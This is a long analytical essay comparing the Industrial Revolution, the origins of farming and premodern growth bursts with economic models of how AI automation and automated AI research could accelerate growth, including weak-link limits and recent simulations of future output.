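Total growth can rise gradually even when part of the economy changes very suddenly. In a hypothetical economy, one industry starts at 1% of output and grows by 7% a year, roughly the pace of British cotton after 1770, while everything else grows by 0.5%. Total growth is just under 0.6% in the first year, 0.7% after twenty years and 1.4% after forty-five. It accelerates smoothly even though no industry's growth rate changes. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1999 that a country whose economic structure changes as it grows cannot accelerate as suddenly as Rostow imagined.

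The arithmetic supports Rostow's leading sectors but not his take-off. Historians can therefore agree on the growth figures and still disagree about whether there was a revolution. In 1992 Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued that national totals had hidden real breaks in regional specialisation and in the work of women and children. They also distrusted the totals because Crafts had assumed that services grew no faster than industry, and because small firms that left no records may have done much of the innovating. Their best evidence came from Crafts's own test of industrial output in seven European countries, which found a long rise in trend growth only in Britain and Hungary. The test missed the industrialisation of Germany and Russia, so it may have missed other changes too.

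Peter Temin added that Britain exported a wide range of manufactures, from pottery to soap, as well as cotton and iron, which suggests that many industries were improving. Crafts and Harley replied with a trade model in which farming runs into diminishing returns and population grows quickly. The model produced broad exports without broad technical progress, so we cannot tell from exports whether technical progress was broad. There is a clearer break in the number of patents, which grew by 0.54% a year before 1757 and by 3.63% a year afterwards, though people may also have become more inclined to patent their inventions.

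Another reason to believe in a break is that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate productivity growth after 1810 at 16% per decade, rather than 5%, if they treat the importance of land as fixed. They prefer the lower figure because land became less important. Coal needs very little land, unlike draught animals, human muscle and firewood. It supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700 and 92% in 1850, by which time total energy use had increased more than tenfold. Bouscasse and colleagues classify this as a change in the structure of production rather than higher productivity, but the classification doesn't affect how fast output grew. Hansen and Prescott's model describes the same change.

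The strongest defence is that the Industrial Revolution was new because growth did not stop, and that the speed of its early decades matters much less. Mokyr argues that earlier bursts of invention faded because people knew that a technique worked without knowing why, which made it hard to improve or extend. From the eighteenth century, scientists and craftsmen shared more of what they knew, and each advance made others easier.

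The British record fits this claim fairly well. Output per person grew by about 1% a year from 1822 to 1913 while the population grew rapidly, which would have pushed incomes down in a Malthusian economy. Mokyr estimates that without the Industrial Revolution, British output per person could have been a fifth lower in 1830 than in 1760.

Lasting growth is hard to recognise early, because a long but temporary period of high wages would look much like the start of modern growth for its first hundred years. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, population responded so slowly to wages before industrialisation that it took between 116 and 354 years to make up half of any population loss. Modest productivity growth could therefore keep wages high for centuries, as may have happened in ancient Rome or Song China. Wages would fall back only after productivity stopped growing, and then slowly.

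### The wait before growth appeared

The Industrial Revolution is the only well-documented change of growth mode, and it took generations to show in national figures. In 1769, Richard Arkwright patented the water frame and James Watt patented his improved steam engine. Output per person did not grow by 1% a year until the 1820s, more than two centuries after productivity began to grow in about 1600. Investment reached 10% of national income some time between the 1830s and the 1860s. In 1800, even perfect national accounts would have shown output per person growing more slowly than it had a century earlier.

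Steam was slow to raise growth, so a slow start would be weak evidence against transformative AI. But the British record is also evidence against expecting explosive growth within a few years of the decisive invention, since this did not happen in Britain.

The wait could be much shorter this time if it depends on how fast the old economy was already growing. British output then took 115 years to double, and the wait from the patents of 1769 to the 1820s was a little under half that. World output now doubles in 20 to 25 years, so an equivalent wait would be about ten years. If the British wait is measured from 1600, it lasted about two doublings, which would now take four or five decades. These are rough figures from a single case, and they assume that the wait does depend on the earlier growth rate.

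Rostow's record shows how easy it is to announce a take-off too early. He announced China's while the country was in a famine that killed tens of millions, and its rapid growth dates from around 1980. He dated Turkey's take-off to 1937, but added in a footnote that it remained to be seen whether Turkey had made the transition. Habakkuk concluded that observers can confirm self-sustaining growth only after it has lasted a long time. By that standard, Altman's 2025 announcement that "the takeoff has started" cannot be confirmed yet.

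## The agricultural revolution and the objection to a single world sequence

Most accounts of a coming AI age describe two earlier transitions, the shift from foraging to farming and the Industrial Revolution. The Industrial Revolution began in one country, which left good records, but the shift to farming began separately in many places, took thousands of years and sometimes reversed. This makes it hard to treat farming as the start of a single age for the whole world.

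### How farming began

In *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (2014), Larson, Piperno and colleagues counted at least 11 regions where people independently domesticated plants or animals. Most of these domestications happened from 12,000 to 9,000 years ago or from 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. Spengler's December 2025 map, *22 independent or nearly independent centers of plant domestication*, doubles that number, though people in the "nearly independent" centres may have borrowed the idea from neighbours.

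Wild wheat scatters its ripe grains, while domesticated wheat keeps them on the stalk and so depends on people to sow it. In wheat, barley and rice, this change took about 2,000 to 4,000 years to become universal, though some researchers had argued that strong selection could produce it in one or two centuries. The slow pace suggests that nobody was breeding for it. People who cut stalks with sickles bring home more of the grains that stay attached, so the trait spreads when they sow part of the harvest. Crops that farmers pick one at a time may have changed faster. One American squash lost its bitterness within about 800 years of the first evidence of its domestication.

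Some specialists still argue that agriculture began quickly. *Synchronous Environmental and Cultural Change in the Emergence of Agricultural Economies* describes two positions on the Near East. In one, people in south-eastern Turkey and northern Syria deliberately domesticated a package of crops in a short time, and the crops spread from there. In the other, different crops changed slowly in different places. *Resilience at the Transition to Agriculture*, by archaeologists who worked at Chogha Golan, an early site in Iran, describes the single core area as an abandoned hypothesis.

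People also kept their older sources of food. Wallace, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Re-analysis of archaeobotanical remains from pre- and early agricultural sites*, found no evidence that people in south-west Asia ate a narrower range of wild plants as farming began. Some societies gave up crops altogether. The historian Walter Scheidel, in *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022), repeats several cases from a book he otherwise criticises. Cereal growing lapsed in central and northern Europe after 4500 BC, and around 3300 BC people in Britain gave up cereals and gathered hazelnuts instead, while keeping pigs and cattle.

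Farming probably made individuals less healthy at first. In a 2022 study, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the skeletons and DNA of 167 prehistoric Europeans. Relative to the height their genes predicted, early farmers were almost 4 centimetres shorter than the foragers before them. The gap shrank to under 3 centimetres, and was no longer statistically clear, after the researchers adjusted for differences in ancestry. Skeletons can also mislead, because someone who dies quickly of an infection leaves healthier-looking bones than someone who survives it for years. Worse health is compatible with a growing population, as in the Malthusian pattern, since settled families could have children closer together.

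The archaeological evidence does little to weaken the claim that history divides into growth periods. In Hanson's model, farming overtakes hunting in about 4856 BC, four or five thousand years after the first domesticated cereals, so his farming mode already allows for a very slow start. The evidence is a bigger problem for popular versions of the story in which an agricultural revolution quickly transformed the world.

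The objection is a bigger problem for the claim that the cause is known. The earliest centres of farming cluster around the end of the last ice age, so a warmer and more stable climate probably made farming possible. That does not explain why other regions started thousands of years later. *Human-Plant Coevolution* criticises theories that give a single explanation for all these cases, which arose in very different circumstances. If farming had to wait for the climate to change, it is a poor precedent for a transition that depends on inventing better machines.

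The many origins of farming also support the view that large transitions are likely. People in at least 11 regions took up farming without learning it from one another, so it was probably not a fluke. The Industrial Revolution began only once, so there is no similar way to check whether it was likely.

### Farming without a fixed path to the state

In most stage theories, farming brought villages, then cities, kings and laws. The political scientist James Scott challenged this story in *Against the Grain* (2017). According to the review by LSE (2017), he argued that early states rested on violence more than consent, may have lowered living standards, and were prone to collapse. Historians overrate them because states left tax lists and royal genealogies, while people living outside them left far fewer records. Scott also argued that the first states depended on cereals because grain ripens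 above ground at a predictable time and stores well, so tax collectors could easily find and take it.

Scott thought the best explanation for why the world's population hardly grew between 10,000 and 5000 BC was epidemics caused by crowding people and animals together. The explanation is plausible, but the population figures behind it are guesses. In his 2019 review of *Against the Grain*, the archaeologist Guy Middleton pointed out that Scott says he has no expertise in archaeology and takes his examples from Mesopotamia, Egypt and China. A harsher reviewer quoted on Book Marks objected to Scott's assumption that states need settled farming and his use of the word "earliest".

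The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow went further in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They denied that there was an agricultural revolution, and argued that people chose their political arrangements much more freely than stage theories allow. Foragers began putting up carved stone pillars at Göbekli Tepe in Turkey around 9000 BC, without farms or, apparently, chiefs. Teotihuacan in Mexico had around 100,000 residents and apparently no king for several centuries.

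Graeber and Wengrow's main case is Cahokia, a hierarchical city of perhaps 15,000 people near present-day St Louis. It arose in the eleventh century and was empty by the end of the fourteenth. Many people in eastern North America then moved away from grain farming, which Graeber and Wengrow interpret as a deliberate rejection of rulers. They treat this as proof that farming need not lead to monarchy, because the Americas had no contact with Eurasia's states before 1492.

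Scheidel agrees that farming began slowly and that reversals were common, but denies that this changes the long-run pattern. The first large-scale societies all arose in regions where people had domesticated crops early. Regions that never produced one usually had crops that were not very productive or were hard to store or seize, like New Guinea's bananas and yams. In Central America and the Andes, about 7,000 years passed between the first crops and the first states. North Americans began domesticating plants only in the fifth millennium BC and received maize much later, so the lack of a lasting state there before 1492 is not surprising.

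His argument that states need farming is strong, because a state without farming would refute it and no early state lacked farming. It is weaker on whether farming eventually leads to a state, because it allows a delay of 7,000 years, so almost any region without a state can count as not yet ready. The crop explanation was also proposed after scholars knew which regions had produced states. It does give a mechanism, though, and Scott's argument about taxes supports the same one.

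Scheidel also accuses Graeber and Wengrow of confusing how much land states controlled with how many people they ruled. Much of the world's land lay outside states for most of the past 5,000 years, but around 1 CE up to three quarters of humanity lived in four Eurasian empires. He is most critical of their remark that the balance between freedom and determinism in history is "largely a matter of taste". DeLong (2025), whose output series Hanson used, endorsed Scheidel's review and dismissed the book as speculative nonfiction.

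Graeber and Wengrow also say that defenders of European society promoted stage theories to disarm its Indigenous critics. According to Chicago Review's *The Dawn of Everything*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah disputes this and does not accept that such theories came mostly from conservatives. As with Popper's politics, the motive does not determine whether the theory is true.

Both books weaken theories that, like Toffler's, treat each age as a package of technology, politics and culture. They weaken Hanson's and Karnofsky's accounts much less, because those accounts concern total output and do not depend on a particular form of government. If machines did bring a new growth mode, the history of farming suggests that political arrangements under it could vary widely for a very long time.

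### Bursts of growth that faded

The sociologist Jack Goldstone has a different objection, about growth itself. In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002), he rejected the usual picture of premodern economies as stagnant apart from occasional crises. He called bursts in which population, living standards, cities and technology all advanced together "efflorescences". His *Dating the Great Divergence* (2021) lists Athens under Pericles, Rome under the Antonines, the caliphate of Baghdad, Song China, medieval Europe, Renaissance Italy and golden-age Holland.

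Each burst began with a cluster of improvements in farming, transport, energy or government, and lasted a few decades. Once the improvements had spread through the economy, the large gains ended and population growth absorbed the rest. Goldstone says that societies usually kept the techniques and the higher income for generations, which he calls a ratchet effect.

Holland is the best-documented case. Between the 1540s and the 1590s, output per person rose by about 56% and population by 37%. Services grew from 48% to 65% of output in two decades. Total output had quadrupled by the 1640s, but barely grew for more than a century afterward. In 1800–07, output per person was 4.4% above its level in the 1590s.

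During the fifty good years, Dutch output per person grew by about 0.9% a year, close to Britain's rate for most of the nineteenth century. An observer with perfect Dutch figures in 1590 would have had almost as good a case for announcing a new age as one with Britain's figures in 1870.

Song China (960–1279) is more disputed. Edwards (2013), in *Economic Revolution*, claims that an economic revolution began there long before England's, with slow growth per person. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, agree that productivity rose in the first part of the period and that the region around the capital, Kaifeng, was the richest in Eurasia. But population grew so fast that output per person did not rise. Their figures start in the 980s, so they don't cover any earlier rise in income.

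The economic historian Stephen Broadberry replied to Goldstone in a paper also titled *Dating the Great Divergence* (2020). He said that the word efflorescence covers two patterns. In Italy, Spain and China, incomes rose and later fell back, leaving no long-run gain. In Britain and Holland, they rose and then held steady until the next rise. If the second pattern had been normal, incomes would have crept upwards for most of history, and in most places they did not. Broadberry and Zhai add that north-western Europe pulled ahead because its economies shrank less often and less severely, not because they grew faster in good times.

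Hanson's equations treat all such bursts as errors around smooth curves. This matters little for Holland, which had 337,000 people in the 1540s, fewer than one in a thousand of the world's population, so even a fourfold rise in its output hardly affects the world total. A burst in China would affect it much more. If a region produces a quarter of the world's output and doubles it in a century, while everywhere else grows at Hanson's farming rate of about 0.08% a year, world output grows by about 0.27% a year over that century, more than three times the farming rate.

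The bursts also had lasting effects, so they are not random errors that cancel out. Even where incomes fell back, population often stayed higher, and so did total output. Holland had 749,000 people in the early nineteenth century, more than twice as many as before its golden age. The slow growth of the farming mode may be largely an average of such episodes. A model with two or three modes can still describe that average, so this does not refute the claim about periods. However, the equations do not show what produced the average.

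Hanson's forecast is more vulnerable. It draws on the accelerations that lasted, while Goldstone lists seven that did not. Those seven were far too small to count as growth modes, though nobody living through one could have known that. Goldstone also thinks Britain's growth lasted because steam engines, experimental science and skilled craftsmen came together there, a combination he considers unlikely to have arisen anywhere else. If he is right, the second of the two transitions behind the forecast was partly luck, but this is very hard to test with only one case.

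### One total for several worlds

Economists who fit a curve to world output treat the world as a single economy, but before about 1500 it was several. Although Kremer relied on this separation when he compared isolated regions, his equation for the whole world assumes that an idea from Peru could help a farmer in China.

Treating the world as a single economy affects the results. In Kremer's model, an isolated region's growth rate is proportional to its own population. Suppose one region has nine tenths of the world's people and another has one tenth. While they are separate, world population grows at only 82% of the rate that the total would imply (0.9² + 0.1²). Once ships connect them and ideas spread, the growth rate rises by about a fifth without any new invention. If the regions were equal in size, it would double. Part of any acceleration after 1500 could therefore come from joining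 separate economies, which can happen only once.

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz raised a related problem in *The Great Divergence* (2000). He described the world before 1800 as having several centres, none of them dominant, and objected to comparing Britain with all of China, which is closer in size and variety to all of Europe. He thought Britain should instead be compared with a rich region such as the Yangzi Delta, which had 31 to 37 million people in about 1750. He found that such regions were still surprisingly similar in farming, trade and handicrafts at that time. Western Europe then pulled ahead, in his view largely because Britain had well-placed coal and the Americas supplied resources that it could not have grown at home.

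Pomeranz first placed the break in about 1800. Broadberry and Zhai date it to about 1700, and say that he now accepts an eighteenth-century date. They found that output per person in the Yangzi Delta was broadly level with the leading parts of north-western Europe until about 1700, then fell for a long time while Britain's rose.

World figures for the eighteenth century combine these opposite movements. In Maddison's estimates, China supplied about 45% of the growth in world output between 1700 and 1820, and Britain about 8%. Maddison assumed that Chinese income per person stayed constant, so China's share is probably too high, but Britain's would be small even after a correction. Most of the acceleration in world output during the classic years of the Industrial Revolution came from population growth in farming societies. The industrial mode dominated the total only later, after a few countries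 had grown much faster than the rest for several generations. A global growth mode can therefore reflect one region outgrowing the others, and its cause may lie entirely within that region.

Defenders of the world total reply that adding regions together removes local accidents. A famine in one place and a golden age in another partly cancel, leaving the general trend. This works best with many regions of similar size, and less well when one country has a quarter of the world's people. It also works less well for plagues such as the Black Death, which struck many connected regions at once.

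The better reply is that, on any plausible figures, population grew faster after farming began. On McEvedy and Jones's figures, it doubled about every 1,700 years on average between 10,000 BC and 1500. Humans had existed for nearly 200,000 years before farming. If population had grown that fast from the start, the descendants of a single couple would have doubled in number more than a hundred times by 10,000 BC, and 32 doublings are enough to reach eight billion. Average growth before farming must therefore have been much slower, even if the ancient estimates are several times too high or too low. Scheidel points out that Graeber and Wengrow themselves accept that farming allowed an enormous increase in human numbers.

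This argument supports only the first of the three claims, and only for farming. It doesn't show when the change happened, and it would hold equally if the acceleration had been smooth. The choice of unit matters most for the claim about causes. Climate and local plants shaped farming in each region, while coal, colonies and craftsmen may have mattered in one part of Europe, so the whole world need not have moved from one period to the next because of a single cause.

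## How AI could raise the growth rate, and what holds it back

Falling birth rates weakened Kremer's feedback loop between population and ideas. But an economy can still use its output to build more computers and robots, and if these machines can do people's work, including research, more output again leads to more ideas, which raise output further.

### Machines that build machines

Three equations are enough to show how this could speed up growth:

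- Output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)
- New machines each year = s × output
- New ideas each year = q × (research spending)^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, K is machines and other capital, and L is the number of workers, which stays fixed. The exponent α is capital's share of production, which has averaged about 0.35 in American business since 1950. The simplest way to represent AI taking over human work is to raise α. The economy invests a share s of its output in machines and spends another fixed share on research. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and φ is negative if ideas get harder to find as they accumulate.

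With α at 0.35, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 27%, so investment alone cannot keep growth going. If machines do all the work, α is 1 and output is A × K, so doubling the machines doubles output. Suppose the economy invests 20% of output, machines wear out at 5% a year, and each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year. Capital then grows at 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, an ordinary rate. But if better technology doubles A, capital grows at 11% a year and keeps growing at that rate. If production still needed workers, the same improvement would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

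In a revised version of their review, Trammell and Korinek find this result robust and expect workers' share of income to fall sharply. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own.

The equations show why. With workers still necessary, growth becomes hyperbolic only if

λ/(1−φ) × 1/(1−α) > 1

The fraction λ/(1−φ) measures the returns to research. Economists' estimates for the whole American economy put λ at about 1 and φ at about −2, so the fraction is about a third, and research effort has to rise eightfold to double the stock of ideas. The fraction 1/(1−α) measures the economic feedback, in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more machines. With α at 0.35, the product of the two fractions is 0.51. Ideas then get harder to find faster than extra output can pay for more research, and growth fades unless the population grows.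 With the same returns to research, α would have to pass two thirds before growth became hyperbolic. As α approaches 1, the second fraction grows without limit, so the product exceeds 1 however hard ideas are to find.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models AI as gradually taking over the tasks that make up production and research. Full automation of both can produce explosive growth, but any tasks that still need people may limit it. In 2021 William Nordhaus described another route, in which machines substitute so easily for labour that the economy can keep growing by adding machines alone. He called the outcome a supply-side singularity. It requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, and most estimates are below 1.

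### A loop inside AI research

AI developers could close a smaller feedback loop much sooner, because software research needs few physical tasks. If AI can do all of this research, better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Because the number of computers is fixed, there is no economic feedback, and the condition for hyperbolic growth is λ/(1−φ) > 1, using values for software instead of the whole economy.

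Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that researchers usually estimate this ratio by comparing growth rates. If research inputs doubled over some period while the quality of algorithms rose fourfold, quality doubled twice for each doubling of inputs, and the ratio is 2. If quality rose only 1.4-fold, the ratio is about a half and the loop dies out. The paper argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay the explosion. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a thousand researchers cannot finish in a day what takes one researcher a thousand days.

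The usual model also treats many weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out the absurd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the research output of a given amount of computing power on automated tasks, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Progress in either one feeds back into research, and researchers can estimate the strength of each effect from observable growth rates.

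A feedback loop alone is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI has long had feedback loops, and reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for the case where capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The need for humans, computing power or data can break the loop, though higher output may pay for more computing power and data.

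Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine both kinds of feedback. In their model, progress in one field of research raises productivity in others (better chips speed up work on algorithms, for example), and higher output funds more research in every field. Growth becomes superexponential if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

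The six-year figure depends on full automation of software research, which the simulation assumes. The small amount of automation needed elsewhere is more surprising. Davidson and colleagues find that tasks AI cannot do would not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. Most of the disagreement about AI and growth is over whether it will advance that fast.

### Weak links

The formula A × K^α × L^(1−α) overstates how easily machines can replace people. It implies that an economy with unlimited machines would have unlimited output even if most of the work still needed people. In practice, production cannot do without some tasks, and these weak links limit total output when other tasks become cheap. Kremer modelled this problem in another 1993 paper and named his theory after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

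Economists measure how easily one task can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Below 1, every task is essential. The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5, because the tasks then combine like this:

1/output = 1/task 1 + 1/task 2

If both tasks are at 2, output is 1. Raising the first to infinity removes its term, but output rises only to 2.

The same method shows what would happen if software became infinitely cheap and plentiful. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with output set at 1, it accounts for 0.02 of the right-hand side and everything else for 0.98. Infinite software removes the 0.02, which raises output to 1/0.98, or about 1.02, so the country is only about 2% richer.

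For other elasticities, if the infinitely productive tasks start with a share S of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−S))^(σ/(1−σ))

The result depends heavily on σ, especially when AI takes over a large part of the economy.

| Infinitely productive tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive labour, a third of GDP | +11% | +19% | +50% | +238% |
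| Everything except 5% of GDP | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

In Charles Jones's published essay, the 19% gain in GDP from cognitive labour comes from automating half of the economy's inputs, and it corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same automation would double GDP.

The formula also holds the output of all other tasks constant, so it assumes that the workers AI replaces produce nothing elsewhere. This assumption matters little for software. But if all cognitive workers moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48% with σ at 0.3, rather than 19%. Many accountants would do poorly as electricians, so the true figure is probably between the two.

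The best evidence that σ is below 1 comes from computers. A chip now holds tens of millions of times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it got cheaper. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They set an upper limit on σ because they include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines.

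### How much past growth came from automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the task model to explain past American growth and simulate future growth. In the model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch brings no gain at first, because the two cost the same, but the gain grows as the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

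For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the calculation runs:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × machines' lead

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The baseline includes people's own improvement at their tasks and any other source of productivity. Almost all the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) came instead from machines improving at their tasks faster than people improved at theirs.

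Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving but firms had given them no new tasks after 1950. The improving machines would have become an ever smaller share of costs, and the economy would have lost 87% of its TFP growth. When they froze automation in 1987 for particular industries, the loss ranged from 20% in computers to 57% in motor vehicles.

The often-repeated finding that automation caused about half of past growth comes from Balsinde (2026), a summary of a February 2026 talk on *Past Automation and Future AI*. That share roughly fits motor vehicles, retail and software, but it is lower than the latest figure for business as a whole. It also depends on how automation's contribution is defined, since switching a task from people to machines adds no growth by itself.

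Jones and Tonetti's measurements are less certain than the exact percentages suggest. The loss from freezing automation is 57% if σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, and 134% if σ is 0.5, which means that productivity would have fallen. To estimate automation, they asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one by each date. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate was half as high, the machines' lead falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the baseline explains nearly all the growth.

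### The simulated future

In the simulations, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. In the main case, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. In the fast case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did.

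Commentators often quote a 4% gain in output by 2040 in the main case and 13% annual growth by 2040 in the fast case. Both figures come from earlier versions of the paper, and neither is in the latest version, from March 2026.

| Source | Main case: income per person above the old trend in 2040 | In 2060 | Fast case: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 paper | 4% | 19% | Not included |
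| March 2026 paper | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 slides | 4% | 15% | 13.0% |

Jones and Tonetti first gave the 4% in their January draft, where they warned that the numbers would probably change. The 13% appears in Jones's slides for a talk with the same title as his essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where he calls the fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere".

In the March version, growth in the main case reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Growth is almost the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of tasks forever. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but if people keep 3% of tasks, it falls to the rate at which they improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

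When the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, the outcome depends on a condition much like the one for the simple model:

returns to research × (effect of ideas on people + capital-to-labour ratio × effect of ideas on machines) > 1

The capital-to-labour ratio here is the ratio of their shares of income. For the main case, the left side is 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.56 × 4.13), or about 0.95, so growth doesn't explode but settles at 19% a year after a very long transition. In January, when Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5, the total was 1.40 and growth exploded after 178 years. That time is 1 / (0.40 × 1.4%), where 1.4% is the growth rate, and the same formula gives the date at which the hyperbolic model reaches infinity.

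The total is too close to 1 to settle whether growth eventually explodes. The March paper puts capital's long-run share of income at 36%, but its own formula and listed parameters give 41%. With 41%, the total is about 1.13, and growth does eventually explode. The next few decades would look much the same either way, so the forecast of slow change up to 2060 is more reliable than any statement about the distant future.

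The fast case has a total of about 2, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Simulated growth starts at 4.2% a year in 2020 and passes 6% by 2030. Actual US growth has stayed far below this, so the case can only describe an acceleration that starts after 2020.

### Replies from those who expect faster automation

Economists who forecast a gain of a few percent by 2040 and AI developers who expect a transformed economy disagree mostly about weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds Jones and Tonetti's account of the past very reasonable but doubts it will change any optimist's mind, because a growth economist would have recognised its building blocks ten years ago.

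Coey's best objection is to the model's assumption that new ideas improve machines at every task by the same factor. Real firms would direct research at whatever was holding production back, because a solution there would be worth the most. Jones's favourite example, self-driving cars, suggests that directing research this way may not be enough. They have been a well-funded target since a US government race in 2005, and more than twenty years later they are still spreading slowly. But one hard task that took two decades is weak evidence about how long the others will take, particularly if AI now does much of the research.

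The model also has a single stock of ideas, so AI that improves AI is modelled like any other invention. This leaves out the software loop that Davidson and colleagues study. Coey suggested adding digital workers, which firms could buy in growing numbers to do the tasks now limited by human labour. He also questioned whether the returns to research would stay fixed, since AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work.

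The investor Peter McCluskey, on his blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when developers moved from systems built for one task to systems whose learning carries over to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from that change. Jones and Tonetti give caring for a dementia patient overnight and rewiring a renovated building as examples of work people will probably do for decades. McCluskey expects AI to do better than people by about 2030 at any such task that growth requires, mainly because he expects general-purpose robots by then.

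McCluskey is only partly right that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, because it also matters whether the economy can produce more of each remaining weak link. If energy becomes the limit, machines can build more power stations, so the limit rises with output. But AI will not create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist points out. People are the clearest example of a weak link that the economy cannot produce quickly, so McCluskey's robots would remove the most important limit but not all of them.

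The dispute is therefore mostly about timing. McCluskey says that with his assumptions, Jones's model should produce growth rates like the ones he expects. This is plausible, because even in the model's main case growth explodes once machines take over the last human tasks.

### Data as a by-product of work

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, give a different reason to think that AI will eventually take over the last human tasks. AI systems need data on each job they do, and much of it comes from people doing that job. For example, call transcripts can train an AI to handle calls. More data improves the AI, which lets firms automate more tasks and collect more data.

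Weak links help automation in this model because the economy has to keep doing every essential task, including those AI does badly, and doing them produces the data machines learn from. If tasks are easy to substitute, firms concentrate on the ones AI already does well, and the others never produce enough data for machines to learn them. Full automation follows when tasks are complementary enough relative to how fast the returns to data diminish. It also follows, however easily tasks substitute for one another, if data from each task helps with similar tasks and these spillovers connect the whole economy.

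The last stretch of automation is slow. With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If it halved whenever the elapsed time doubled, a share of 40% after ten years would be 20% after twenty, 10% after forty and 5% after eighty. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people still do them more cheaply.

If firms can accumulate capital, growth instead reaches infinity in finite time, even if tasks are strongly complementary, returns to data diminish steeply and machines wear out quickly. Unlike in Nordhaus's model, capital and labour do not have to be easy substitutes before that point. Farboodi and colleagues also find that long-run wages stagnate, because workers train their own replacements.

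The explosion depends partly on assuming that data never loses its value. This is generous, since records of how an office worked in 2010 are probably of little use for running one today. The result also doesn't specify when the explosion would happen, and it is compatible with the long wait in Jones and Tonetti's simulations.

### What the models take from history

None of these models uses growth rates from before the twentieth century. Jones and Tonetti's figures for automation start in 1950, and estimates of the returns to software research rely on far more recent trends. Even if output had grown at a constant rate from the first farms until 1700, doubling the machines in a fully automated economy would still double its output.

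Jones and Tonetti's simulations also weaken the argument that growth must stay at 2% because it has done so for 150 years. In their main case, growth starts at that steady rate and then accelerates as the automation that sustained it speeds up. But their rate of automation is also a trend in Popper's sense. It reflects how American firms used the machines available between 1950 and 2023, and it could rise or fall if the machines change.

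Even a perfect record of hyperbolic growth up to 1960 would support only one of the AI forecast's two premises, that feedback between output and ideas can outrun diminishing returns when output produces things that can do every kind of work. People met that condition because each generation could farm, build and invent. The other premise is that machines will meet it too, and estimates of ancient populations are not evidence about what robots will be able to do.

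## What a new growth mode would look like in the statistics

If machines take over every kind of work, the change should start in a small part of the economy. In Hanson's equations, a new growth mode grows inside the old economy at close to its final speed long before it noticeably affects total output. Economists could therefore find one early by looking for a small sector with very fast growth, if they could tell it apart from the many fast-growing sectors that never become new growth modes.

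### How a small sector moves the total

A sector's contribution to economic growth is its share of output times its own growth rate. A sector that doubles every year adds 1 percentage point to growth when it makes up 1% of output and 10 points when it makes up 10%. The table shows a sector that starts at 0.1% of output and doubles every year while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year.

| Years from the start | Sector's share of output | Growth of total output over the next year |
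|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 9.4% | 12% |
| 10 | 43% | 45% |

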